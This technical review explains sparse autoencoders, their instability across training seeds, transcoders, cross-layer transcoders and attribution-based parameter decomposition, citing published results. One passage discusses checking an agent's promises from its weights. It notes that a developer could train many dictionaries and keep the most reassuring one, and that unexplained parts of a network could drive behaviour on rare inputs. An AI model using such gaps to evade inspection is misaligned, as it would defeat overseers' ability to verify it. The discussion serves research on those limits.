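# Parameter decomposition and the stability of the units found inside neural networks

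## Units of explanation and why repeat runs should agree

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how the processes inside a trained neural network produce its outputs. A large network is too big to describe number by number, so researchers split it into parts, explain the parts, and try to build an account of the whole from them. A *unit* is any part produced by such a split. The most widely used method, the sparse autoencoder, splits the network's internal signals. Parameter decomposition, a newer family of methods, splits the network's stored numbers instead. One reason to look at alternatives to sparse autoencoders is that training one twice on the same network produces partly different units.

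### Weights, activations and directions

A neural network is a calculation with two kinds of numbers. Training adjusts the *weights*, or parameters, which then stay fixed. *Activations* are the intermediate results, and they change with every input. A language model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words). At each layer, the activations for each token form a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, which one can picture as an arrow in a space with that many dimensions.

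Most weights sit in matrices, and a matrix turns one activation vector into another. Take the multilayer perceptron (MLP), one of the two building blocks of the transformer, the design behind current language models. (The other block, attention, moves information between tokens.) Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, give the MLP's standard form as

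output = W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

The vector h is the layer's input, b₁ and b₂ are fixed offsets, and σ is a simple nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each row of W₁ is a direction that one neuron *reads*. Multiplying the row with h gives a number that is large when h points strongly along that direction. Adding the offset and applying σ turns this number into the neuron's activation. The matching column of W₂ is the direction that the neuron *writes*, because the layer adds this column to its output in proportion to the activation. The output joins the residual stream, a running sum that every layer reads from and adds to.

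The simplest matrix, called a rank-one matrix, has a single read direction v and a single write direction u, and turns h into u(v·h). Every matrix of higher rank is a sum of rank-one matrices, but there are infinitely many ways to choose them, and the choice that a person would find meaningful cannot be identified from the matrix alone.

### More features than dimensions

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes them less suitable as units of explanation than they first appear. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

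The leading explanation is *superposition*, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature is roughly a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French", and researchers usually assume that each feature has its own direction in activation space. A space of n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with n.

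In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed the effect in a network small enough to draw. They trained it to compress five features into two dimensions and recover them through a ReLU. When the features were active most of the time, the network represented the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

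Superposition causes interference, since reading one feature's direction also picks up a little of its neighbours. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) give an example with three directions in a plane, 120° apart. If only the first feature is active, with strength t, the three readings are t, −t/2 and −t/2. A ReLU sets the negative readings to zero, so recovery is exact. If all three features are active with equal strength, their vectors sum to zero, the same result as when nothing is active. Superposition is therefore useful only if features are *sparse*, meaning rarely active and so rarely active together. For large language models, superposition remains a hypothesis. Barez and colleagues point out that neurons can respond to several features even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

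### The sparse autoencoder

If activation vectors are sums of a few directions from a long list, one can try to recover the list. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained to do this. It rewrites an activation vector x as

x ≈ x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

where the dᵢ are the directions in a learned dictionary, each of length one, and the numbers fᵢ(x) say how much of each direction is present. Most of the fᵢ(x) are zero on any given input. A *latent* is one entry of the dictionary. It has a read direction in the SAE's first half, the encoder, which computes fᵢ(x), and a write direction dᵢ in the second half, the decoder. Training in the original style minimises

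‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ |fᵢ(x)|

averaged over many activation vectors. The first term penalises bad reconstruction. The second, the L1 penalty, pushes the fᵢ(x) towards zero, with λ setting how hard. The dᵢ need a fixed length because otherwise training could cut the penalty by shrinking every fᵢ and lengthening every dᵢ, with no gain in sparsity. A later variant, TopK, drops the penalty: it keeps the k largest values on each input and sets the rest to zero.

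Dictionaries are usually much larger than the layer they describe. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on a layer of 512 neurons. Neither version of the loss accounts for what later layers do with x, so an SAE describes the activations at one place without showing whether the network uses them in the way the dictionary suggests.

### Why two runs should agree

Training an SAE starts from random weights and improves them step by step. The *seed* is the number that fixes the random choices, so changing it changes the starting point. If the network has one list of features and the SAE finds it, the starting point should not matter. *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* (2022), an early report from the AI safety company Conjecture, states the idea this way: a dictionary can be wrong in many ways but right in only one.

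The report's toy experiment supported this. It used artificial activations built from a known list of directions, with twice as many directions as dimensions, and SAEs with suitable settings recovered the list almost completely. On a small real language model, dictionaries of different sizes often contained quite different directions, though one of the researchers later suspected that too little training was the cause.

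Disagreement between repeat runs is stronger evidence against the units being real than agreement is in favor of it. Two runs that agree may share a bias, since they have the same loss and the same data. Bricken and colleagues allow for this when they treat recurring features as evidence that features are "real", or at least reproducible. If two equally good runs disagree, the best defense of the units is that each run may have found a different part of one longer list.

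### Matching units from different runs

Comparing two runs takes some care, because latents have no natural order. Latent 17 in one run may correspond to latent 20,341 in the other. The standard measure of likeness is cosine similarity, which is 1 for two directions that coincide and 0 for two that are perpendicular. The remaining choice is which latents to compare. Suppose each of two runs has three latents, with these similarities:

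| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| A3 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

*Mean max cosine similarity* (MMCS) averages the highest value in each row, which gives (0.95 + 0.80 + 0.90)/3 ≈ 0.88. But A1 and A2 both have B1 as their best match, and no unit in run A has B2. Starting from run B and averaging the highest value in each column gives (0.95 + 0.30 + 0.90)/3 ≈ 0.72, so the score depends on which run comes first.

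*Hungarian matching*, named after the algorithm that computes it, pairs every latent in one run with a different latent in the other so that the total similarity is as high as possible. Here it pairs A1 with B1, A2 with B2 and A3 with B3, again with an average similarity of about 0.72. If a pair must reach 0.7 to count as the same unit, two of the three latents recur. An average doesn't show this breakdown. An MMCS of 0.7 could mean that every latent has a mediocre match, or that most have an excellent one and the rest have none.

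### Feature splitting

Even if a method found the same units on every run, researchers would still have to choose the dictionary size, and the units change with it. Bricken and colleagues found one latent for base64 (a way of writing data as letters and digits) in a dictionary of 512 latents. With 4,096 latents, they found three: one mostly for letters, one mostly for digits, and one for strings that encode ordinary text. With 16,384, they found many more. When a broad unit is replaced by several narrower ones like this, it is called *feature splitting*.

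Bricken and colleagues interpret splitting as a change of resolution, in which small dictionaries summarise a larger set of true features. The base64 case supports this interpretation, because the third latent picked out a real distinction that nobody had looked for. But splitting can also come from the loss alone. Shi and colleagues describe a test by Makelov and colleagues on artificial data with two underlying features. Over a wide range of penalty weights, a randomly built dictionary of 1,000 latents achieved a lower loss than the best dictionary of two latents. Splitting a unit in a larger dictionary therefore does not necessarily reveal anything new about the network.

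### The seed study

*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) gives the clearest statement of the problem. Paulo and Belrose took the output of the sixth MLP of Pythia 160M, a small open language model, and trained two TopK SAEs on it. Both SAEs had 32,768 latents and were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so only the random starting weights differed. The researchers ran Hungarian matching twice, once on read directions and once on write directions. They counted a latent as shared if both matchings paired it with the same latent in the other SAE and both similarities were at least 0.7.

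By that test, the two dictionaries shared 42% of their latents. The similarities fell into two clusters, one of close matches and one of pairs with little in common, so the result does not depend only on the choice of 0.7 as the threshold. Matching each latent to its nearest neighbour, instead of using Hungarian matching, gave almost the same fraction. On Llama 3 8B, a much larger model, the shared fraction was about 30% with 131,000 latents per dictionary.

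Paulo and Belrose trained seven more SAEs, making nine, and about 35% of latents still appeared in only one. That fraction fell slowly as runs were added, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero. Each run may still be finding a different part of one large set of features, in which case every latent would eventually have a match in another run. Nine runs are not many to extrapolate from, but they give little support to the idea that a modest number of repeats would find the whole set.

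Some of the unmatched latents are interpretable. One responds to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and a language model given only that description could tell with 86.5% accuracy which text samples activated it. Its assigned partner in the other run had a similarity of 0.10 to it and responded to something else. On average, though, latents that recur in more runs are easier to describe. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues later found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) that unstable latents contribute little to reconstruction.

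Agreement between runs depends a good deal on training choices. It fell with larger dictionaries and with more latents active at once, and rose with longer training. SAEs with ReLU and an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK ones. Earlier studies of GPT-2 reported more than 90% agreement partly because they used ReLU and smaller dictionaries. But ReLU dictionaries may reconstruct activations less well. They did in one comparison on Pythia 160M in *Beyond SAEs* (2026), where they scored 0.82 for consistency across seeds against 0.78 for TopK.

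Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences between runs to the loss, which has many local optima (solutions that no small change improves). Different starting points lead to different optima. In the conference version (Paulo and Belrose, 2026), they add that TopK may make this worse because its output jumps when one latent displaces another among the k largest. They conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up activation space, but should not be taken as the list of features the network truly uses.

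### What this means for reading commitments from weights

Paulo and Belrose mention the hope that a full list of features would let people check a claim such as "a model will never lie". Suppose a developer publishes an agent's weights and says that the agent will keep its agreements, because a certain latent is active whenever an agreement is in force and blocks any action that would break it. A second inspector trains a dictionary with a new seed and finds no such latent. The agent has not changed, but the inspector cannot check the claim with the new dictionary. The developer could hand over the original dictionary, but the inspector would then have to trust units chosen by the party under inspection, which may have trained fifty dictionaries and kept the most reassuring one. A claim that depends on several units is even more fragile. If each unit had a 42% chance of recurring, independently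 of the others, three units would all recur about 7% of the time. Independence is probably too pessimistic, but the latents that fire least often were the ones with no match in any other run, and a latent for agreements would probably fire rarely on ordinary text.

Better agreement between runs would remove this particular weakness, but agreement can be easy to get and doesn't by itself show that the units are good. Principal component analysis, a classical method that finds the directions along which data vary most, returns essentially the same directions every time. However, it can never return more directions than there are dimensions, so it cannot undo superposition. Researchers can also get agreement by starting every run from the same seed, as Google DeepMind did for Gemma Scope, its public SAE collection.

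Units that recur across runs do not necessarily follow the network's computation. Shi and colleagues distinguish a replacement that preserves a network's behaviour from an account that correctly predicts the effects of interventions it was not fitted to. For example, a table of stored answers can match a calculator on every sum anyone has tried without doing any addition. Units that fail to recur may still be accurate, because two runs can describe the same plane with different pairs of axes.

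A guarantee requires even more, because it has to cover inputs that nobody has tried. The same units could appear in every run and closely match the network's computation on ordinary text, yet leave a small part of the network unexplained. That part could determine what the agent does on some rare input.

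## Dictionaries trained to reproduce a layer's computation or the network's output

The loss of a standard SAE does not depend on what later layers do with the activations, so researchers have tried two other objectives that keep the sparse dictionary but tie it to the network's computation. End-to-end training trains the dictionary to preserve the network's final output, while a transcoder is trained to predict a layer's output from that layer's input.

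### Training on the final output

Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, run the network twice on the same text, once normally and once with the SAE's reconstruction in place of the true activations at layer l. The network's own weights stay frozen. Training the SAE then minimises

KL(ŷ, y) + φ Σᵢ fᵢ(x)

Here y is the original network's probability distribution over the next token, and ŷ is the distribution after the substitution. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two distributions differ and is zero only when they are identical. The second term is the L1 penalty again, with weight φ. A latent that improves the copy of the activations but leaves the output unchanged adds to the penalty without reducing the KL divergence, so training tends to remove it.

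This loss ignores how the network gets from layer l to its output. The later layers could process the substituted activations along a different path and still arrive at the same distribution. To discourage such detours, Braun and colleagues add a term in a second version:

(β/(L − l)) Σₖ ‖â⁽ᵏ⁾ − a⁽ᵏ⁾‖²

The sum, weighted by β, compares the original network's activations a⁽ᵏ⁾ with the activations â⁽ᵏ⁾ that follow the substitution, at the layers k after l. Because the sum excludes layer l itself, the SAE can still leave out information that the later layers don't use. However, the SAE may again capture some unimportant detail, because the later activations contain such detail too.

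The main tests used GPT-2 small, whose average error in predicting the next token (its cross-entropy loss) is 3.139. Three SAEs at layer 6 that raised this loss by similar amounts needed very different numbers of latents:

| Training | Active latents per token | Latents in use overall | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| End-to-end plus later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

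With the same number of active latents, both end-to-end versions raised the loss by less than 45% as much as local training did. Giving the local SAEs a larger dictionary or twice the data did not noticeably narrow the gap. Automated interpretability scores were no worse for the end-to-end versions, but training took 2 to 3.5 times as long. Training with the first loss alone did lead to detours, as activations in every later layer ended up much further from the original ones. The latents also differed a good deal between seeds. Adding the extra term brought the errors in later layers close to those of a local SAE.

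It is less clear how much of this gain comes from better latents. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, trained SAEs locally and switched to a mixture of KL and reconstruction loss for only the last 25 million tokens. This removed 20–50% of the rise in loss and matched full end-to-end training in most settings, though it did worse with only 20 active latents. Adding a rank-two correction to a finished SAE captured more than half of the benefit. Much of the local SAE's disadvantage therefore seems to come from a simple error that several methods can fix without a new dictionary. Scores on SAEBench, a collection of tests of how useful latents are, rose on some tasks and fell on others.

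Braun and colleagues found that latents trained purely end-to-end had little in common with locally trained ones. Quite different dictionaries can apparently preserve the output about equally well, so that criterion does not determine which units are right.

### Following a computation through an MLP

Even with end-to-end training, an SAE does not show how one set of latents produces the next. To find out, a researcher has to trace the latents' effects through the MLP between them. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) explains that this is hard because an SAE latent is usually a mixture of very many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so the effect of an earlier latent on a later one changes with the input. For example, an experiment on one text might show that a latent for Polish surnames activates a later latent, but not whether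 Polish surnames always activate it or whether English surnames do too.

A transcoder replaces the MLP with a wider layer in which few latents are active:

TC(x) = W_dec z(x) + b_dec, where z(x) = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

Training minimises ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ(x). The transcoder has the same architecture as an SAE, but it learns to reproduce the MLP's output instead of the layer's input.

Suppose there is a transcoder for every MLP. Latent i in an early layer writes its direction dᵢ into the residual stream, scaled by its activation zᵢ(x). Latent j in a later layer reads along its own direction eⱼ. The direct contribution of i to the input of j's ReLU is

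zᵢ(x) (dᵢ · eⱼ)

Only the first factor depends on the text. If latent i has activation 4 and the dot product is 0.5, the latent contributes 2, and the 0.5 can be computed from the transcoders' weights without running any text. The same calculation works for the vectors that represent tokens at the start of the network. For one latent in GPT-2 small, the tokens with the strongest direct effect included "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski", which identifies it as a detector of mostly Polish surnames without any example text. A path through attention has a further factor, how strongly one token attends to another, which the method takes as given.

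### How transcoders compare with SAEs

Early comparisons of transcoders and SAEs gave mixed results. Dunefsky and colleagues inspected 50 random latents from each without knowing which were which, and judged 41 transcoder latents and 38 SAE latents interpretable. On three models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, transcoders preserved the network's predictions at least as well as SAEs at the same sparsity. But according to Shi and colleagues, Google DeepMind found in its Gemma Scope release that transcoders were worse than SAEs on the MLP's output at all six layers tested in Gemma 2 2B.

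One possible reason for the poorer results is rank. With 32 active latents, a transcoder acts on nearby inputs like a matrix of rank 32 at most, whereas the MLP it imitates can act like a matrix of much higher rank. In *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) therefore add a *skip connection*, a matrix that carries the input straight to the output:

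f(x) = W₂ TopK(W₁x + b₁) + W_skip x + b₂

They trained SAEs on MLP outputs and skip transcoders on the same MLPs in four models. A language model wrote a description of each latent from example texts, and its descriptions then had to pass several tests. The detection score is the accuracy with which a language model, given only the description, can tell which texts activate the latent. The results with 32 active latents were as follows:

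| Model | Detection, SAE | Detection, skip transcoder | Rise in loss, SAE | Rise in loss, skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 70.2% | 80.9% | 1.10% | 0.73% |
| Pythia 410M | 72.7% | 83.8% | 0.49% | 0.43% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 71.7% | 79.4% | 1.50% | 1.00% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 75.8% | 79.6% | 1.60% | 0.53% |

Two other measures of interpretability, which test whether a description picks out the right tokens and predicts the strength of the activation, also favoured skip transcoders in every model. The plain transcoder, which Paulo and colleagues tested only on Pythia 160M, had a detection score of 78.7%, but it raised the loss by 1.23%, more than the SAE did. The gain in interpretability therefore comes mostly from the new target, while the gain in fidelity comes mostly from the skip connection. That connection is a dense matrix, which Paulo and colleagues do not try to interpret,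 leaving this to later work. Other tests showed little difference. For example, specific latents took over cases that belonged to more general ones about as often in both kinds of dictionary.

### Latents that write to several layers

When consecutive layers strengthen the same signal, a separate transcoder for each layer finds nearly the same latent again and again. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, deal with this by using a *cross-layer transcoder*, in which a latent reads at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. The prediction for layer ℓ is

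ŷ^ℓ = Σ_{ℓ′ ≤ ℓ} W_dec^{ℓ′→ℓ} a^{ℓ′}

where a^{ℓ′} lists the latent activations at layer ℓ′, and each pair of layers has its own matrix of write directions. All layers train together.

In an 18-layer research model, a cross-layer transcoder shortened the paths from input to output. For one prompt, an analogy about capital cities, the average path had 2.3 steps, against 3.7 with a separate transcoder for each layer. For another prompt, the share of influence that passed only through latents, and not through unexplained error, was 0.61, against 0.37 with separate transcoders. Averages over many prompts also favoured the cross-layer transcoder. With every MLP replaced at once, the largest cross-layer transcoder chose the same next token as the original model on about half of the test prompts, which excluded tokens that the model found easy. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026)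 trained a more recent cross-layer transcoder on the 36-layer Qwen3-8B-Base, and it still leaves 27% of the variance in MLP outputs unexplained.

To study one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add the missing error back at each layer and hold the attention patterns fixed. The result matches the original model exactly by construction, so the match is not evidence that the latents are right. Interventions provide a better test. When the researchers ablated a latent in the original model, the effects on other latents had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence their graphs predicted. When they perturbed the original and the replacement in the same way, the effects pointed in similar directions one layer later (cosine similarity about 0.8), but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers.

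### Whether transcoders follow the network's computation

A transcoder can reproduce a layer's output accurately without computing it the way the layer does. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, demonstrates this with a network that computes the absolute value of each input number using two neurons, as |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). A transcoder trained on random sparse inputs learns the same two units for each number. Olah then made 5% of the training inputs identical, with ones in the first three positions and zeros elsewhere. The transcoder learned a latent that responds to this input as a whole and writes the complete answer. The sparsity penalty is lower for one active latent than for three, so training favours this shortcut even though the network does not treat that input specially.

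Olah points out that training layer by layer limits how far such divergence can go. Two sorting algorithms that must agree on the contents of memory after every step are probably the same algorithm. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) reports some evidence from a larger model that fits this. It uses transcoders to model the changes that reasoning training made to a language model's MLPs. When the researchers replaced only some layers, the output moved steadily closer to the original as they kept more of the original layers. This suggests that each replacement approximates its own layer and does not depend on later ones to cancel its errors.

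A stricter test compares Jacobians. A layer's Jacobian is the matrix of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly, so it describes the layer's behavior near a given input. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, examined 13 public transcoders and found many latents whose read and write directions both closely match those of a single neuron. In late layers, these latents often account for about half of all latent activations, and in some models more. At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the similarity between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's was about 0.3 (1 is a perfect match). The neuron-like latents alone scored about the same, while all the others together scored about 0.05.

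Superposition may explain part of the low agreement. Olah expects it to add small effects to the MLP's Jacobian that a good explanation should leave out. That accounts for a score below 1, but not for the near absence of agreement outside the latents that copy neurons. The difference between the two kinds of latents also appears in task accuracy. For addition in Llama 3.1 8B, ablating the contributions of neuron-like latents lowered accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%, while the other latents that write to the same place had no strong effect.

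Shabalin and Piotrowski also dispute that transcoders outperform plain neurons. Ameisen and colleagues had found that transcoders clearly beat a network reduced to its most active neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski found the same at first, but the result reversed when they trained one linear map to correct the reduced layer's output. The neurons then preserved the model's predictions better than transcoders did, even though they reconstructed the layer's output worse.

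The remaining latents may still be useful. Of 1,500 two-word phrases tested, 75.6% had a transcoder latent that responded to that specific phrase, while almost none had such a neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure, though, whether the network itself represents such phrases separately. Their Jacobian test also covers only small interventions, so a latent could predict the effect of a larger one better than its Jacobian suggests.

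Another objection to cross-layer transcoders is that a latent that writes to many layers can bypass the steps in between. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates this in a toy network with a known mechanism. For example, a network might first compute whether exactly one of a and b is true and whether exactly one of c and d is true, then check in its next layer whether both results hold. A cross-layer transcoder can instead use first-layer latents that each recognise one combination of the four inputs and write the final answer directly. Its output is correct, but its explanation leaves out the second step.

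The penalty used by Ameisen and colleagues encourages one latent to write to several layers, rather than a separate latent for each. It depends on the length of the vector formed by joining all of a latent's write directions, which grows only with the square root of their number when they are equally strong. Writing to nine layers therefore makes the vector three times as long as writing to one, whereas nine separate latents would have nine times the total length. TopK doesn't penalize extra write directions at all.

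If these shortcuts were dominant, active latents should be concentrated in the first layers. Zhuo and colleagues let their transcoder distribute 360 active latents per token freely over 36 layers. The number peaked at 14.4 in layer 16, which is among the hardest layers to reconstruct. But layer 3 received 13.8, far more than its difficulty would explain, and the last layer received only 0.9. The bias towards early latents therefore seems real, but many latents are still active in the middle of the network. Shabalin and Piotrowski add preliminary evidence from two other cross-layer transcoders, in which latents that write more to later layers resemble individual neurons less. Shortcuts would produce this pattern, but so would latents that correctly combine the work of several layers, because they would also have no single matching neuron.

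Ameisen and colleagues accept that their graphs are hypotheses that need testing on the original model. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) ran such a test in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, using a separate transcoder for each layer of Qwen-3 models. Given the start of a sentence about someone who handles financial records, the 14-billion-parameter model writes "an", apparently because latents for "accountant" are already active. Ablating such latents made "an" less likely, and strengthening them made it more likely in cases where a model had failed. Strengthening random latents did not help. Tests like this can confirm one step on the inputs tried, but they do not show that the whole dictionary is faithful.

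### Why the weights are the next place to look

A transcoder is a different function from the MLP it replaces, and is usually much wider. The MLP at layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B has 10,240 neurons, while the larger transcoders for it have about 262,000 latents. Even a transcoder that matched the MLP perfectly on all the training text could differ from it on other inputs, as Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge. When they traced a request for malware written in scrambled spelling and capitals, almost everything on the scrambled words was unexplained error, and they could not determine what triggered the refusal.

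Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that this difference in form causes several practical problems. A latent does not correspond to any particular part of the weights, so it gives little guidance on how to edit them, and it is hard to predict from the dictionary how the network will behave on a different kind of text.

Attention is the other difficulty, because transcoders replace only MLPs and the graphs of Ameisen and colleagues take attention patterns as given. If a text contains "Aunt Sally" and later reaches the word "Aunt" again, the graph shows that the model predicts "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier. It doesn't show that attention selected that word because "Aunt" came before it. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer "B" to the label of the correct option without showing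 how the model identified 1945 as correct. Bushnaq and colleagues note that researchers have struggled to apply the same dictionary methods to both attention and MLPs.

Attention layers and MLPs both store their learned behaviour in weight matrices, so parameter decomposition, which splits those matrices, can treat both in the same way. Transcoders overlap with this approach to some extent, since *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) shows that a transcoder can be rewritten as a kind of parameter decomposition. But a transcoder's training does not require its parts to add up to the network's weights.

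## Splitting weights by attribution and by random ablation

Two methods from 2025 split a network's weights into parts that must add up to the original weights. Attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), published in January, uses gradients to estimate which parts matter on each input. Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), published in June, removes random amounts of the parts during training to learn which ones the network can do without.

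### Mechanisms as vectors of weights

All of a network's weight matrices, written out as one long list, form a single vector in *parameter space*, which has one dimension for every weight. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced APD and argued that a network's mechanisms are also vectors in this space. Training builds up a network's abilities through small changes to the weight vector, so it is natural to look for the separate abilities there too. The full vector produces everything the network does, the zero vector produces nothing, and vectors in between could produce part of it. Such a vector can have nonzero entries in many neurons, attention heads and layers, so it can describe a mechanism that spans them.

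Suppose a network has stored the fact that the sky is blue. The weights that store it may be spread across several layers, but together they form one vector. Changing the weights along this vector changes the output on inputs that require the fact, while subtracting the whole vector should make no difference on any other input. Weights can have no effect on an input because, for example, a rank-one piece of a matrix does nothing when the activations are perpendicular to its read direction, and a ReLU neuron's outgoing weights do nothing when the neuron outputs zero.

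The approach assumes that mechanisms combine by addition, which Braun and colleagues call parameter linearity. The assumption holds approximately in theoretical constructions of networks that compute more functions than they have neurons. Whether it also holds in trained language models has to be determined by experiment.

### Three demands on a decomposition

There are infinitely many ways to write a vector as a sum, so Braun and colleagues impose three conditions. The components must sum to the network's weights (parameter-faithfulness). The network should need as few components as possible to produce its output on any one input (minimality). Each component should involve as little computational machinery as possible (simplicity), which in practice means low-rank matrices in few layers.

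Simplicity, minimality and parameter-faithfulness each rule out useless decompositions. Without simplicity, the whole network could count as one component, since it sums to the weights and only one component is ever active. Without minimality, a list of single neurons would qualify, although it would be long and many of the neurons would have several unrelated functions. Without parameter-faithfulness, the components could belong to a different network that happens to give the same outputs.

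Minimality refers to particular inputs, so the decomposition depends on the data. Filan (2025), in *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition*, a podcast interview with one of APD's designers, uses a car as an example. The steering wheel and the speedometer are both active whenever the car is running, so a method that counts active parts might merge them. Sharkey agreed that separating them requires situations in which only one matters. The brakes are easier to separate, because removing them changes nothing on a stretch of road that needs no braking. By the same logic, if no input in the data uses a mechanism, removing it never changes an output, and the three demands hardly constrain which component contains it. This matters for any guarantee about behaviour in rare situations.

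The requirement that the parts sum to the weights is also easy to meet, even with a decomposition that describes nothing inside the real network. Suppose someone invents 99 specialist networks, each of which matches the real network on one task but works in a completely different way. Adding a hundredth component, equal to the real weights minus the sum of the other 99, makes the total exactly right. The decomposition is also minimal, because a single specialist reproduces the output on each task.

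Braun and colleagues exclude such cases with a stricter definition, under which components are unused only if removing any combination of them, wholly or partly, leaves the output unchanged. The invented specialists fail this test because one specialist plus half of another mixes two unrelated networks. Two components that cancel each other's effect on the output also count as used, because removing only one of them changes the output. Bushnaq and colleagues' later paper on a successor to SPD lists this condition as a separate requirement, called mechanistic faithfulness.

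The stricter definition also gives a better reason to expect less feature splitting. If a layer applies the same linear map to every input, a transcoder can describe it with more and more latents, each for a narrower class of inputs. The stricter definition rules out such narrow components because they would interfere with one another under partial removal. Braun and colleagues argue instead that APD would settle on a single component because with extra ones the components would no longer add up to the original weights. But a leftover component can always make up the difference, as the invented specialists show.

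### The shortest description

Minimality and simplicity both follow from the principle of *minimum description length*, according to which the best account of some data is the shortest one. Here the account has to say what the network uses on one input. If there are C components, naming an active one takes log₂ C bits. Each rank-one piece inside it takes another α bits, to record how strongly it acted. The total for input x is

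L_MDL(x) = Σ_c s_c(x) (log₂ C + α Σ_l rank(P_c,l))

where s_c(x) is 1 if component c is active and 0 otherwise, and P_c,l is the part of component c that lies in weight matrix l. The first term counts active components, and the second counts their total rank.

With 1,024 components, naming one takes 10 bits. If α is 8, two rank-one pieces that are both active take 2 × (10 + 8) = 36 bits as separate components, but 10 + 2 × 8 = 26 bits as one. When just one is active, the separate version takes 18 bits and the merged version still takes 26. Merging therefore saves bits on average if both are active on more than 8/18, or about 44%, of the inputs that use either. With α at 20, the threshold rises to 67%. At α = 0 everything merges back into the original network, and as α grows without limit every component ends up with rank one. The number of components thus depends partly on the resolution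 the researcher chooses through α.

The formula penalizes the components used on each input, not the total number of components. Filan asked why a decomposition that uses components 1, 3 and 5 on one input and 2, 4 and 6 on another should score worse than one that reuses the same three. Sharkey answered that training averages over many inputs, which pushes the components towards mechanisms the inputs share. This explanation works only if the network has such mechanisms. Sharkey had not decided whether a natural network has one true decomposition or merely a shortest description. In the second case, several descriptions could be about equally short, and runs with different seeds might find different ones.

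### How APD works

APD trains C components, each with as many numbers as the whole network has weights. A training step begins with a normal run of the original network f on an input x. Backpropagation then gives the gradient, which states how much each output would change if each weight changed slightly. APD combines the gradient with each component P_c to get an *attribution*, an estimate of how much the component matters:

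A_c(x) = √( (1/d) Σ_o ( Σ_i (∂f_o/∂θ_i) P_c,i )² )

Here θ_i is the i-th weight, P_c,i is the component's share of it, and o runs over the d outputs. If the outputs were a linear function of the weights, the inner sum would equal the change in output o from removing the component, apart from its sign. Squaring the inner sums, averaging them over the outputs and taking the square root combines them into one number.

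APD then keeps the k components with the highest attributions and adds them up to give a reduced weight vector κ(x). It runs the network a second time with these weights and compares the two outputs. A second round of backpropagation adjusts the components to bring the outputs closer together, which tends to make the selected components more influential on inputs like this one. The full loss is

L = L_faithfulness + β L_minimality + α L_simplicity

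with

L_faithfulness = Σ_i (θ_i − Σ_c P_c,i)²

L_minimality = D(f(x|θ), f(x|κ(x)))

L_simplicity = Σ_c s_c(x) Σ_l Σ_m |λ_c,l,m|^p

D is a measure of the difference between two outputs, such as the squared error or the KL divergence.

The simplicity term stands in for rank, which training cannot reduce directly because it changes only in whole-number steps. The λ are *singular values*, the strengths of the rank-one pieces in a standard way of splitting a matrix into perpendicular directions. The sum of their p-th powers, with p at most 1, comes from the *Schatten norm*. With p = ½, a matrix with singular values 4 and 0 has a penalty of √4 + √0 = 2, while one with singular values 2 and 2 has a penalty of about 2.8. The penalty therefore favours components with their strength concentrated in few directions. But it also falls when a component shrinks, which conflicts with the requirement that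 the components sum to the weights. In toy networks, APD's components did come out slightly too small.

Like an end-to-end SAE, κ(x) can produce the right output through a different computation from the original network's, so in some experiments Braun and colleagues also matched some of the hidden activations. Matching all of them would probably be too strict, because the active components would then also have to reproduce interference from idle mechanisms. How much to match remains an open problem.

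### Why APD did not scale

Memory was one obstacle. Splitting a network with a million weights into 1,000 components requires storing a billion numbers. If the number of components grows in proportion to the number of weights N, the total grows as N².

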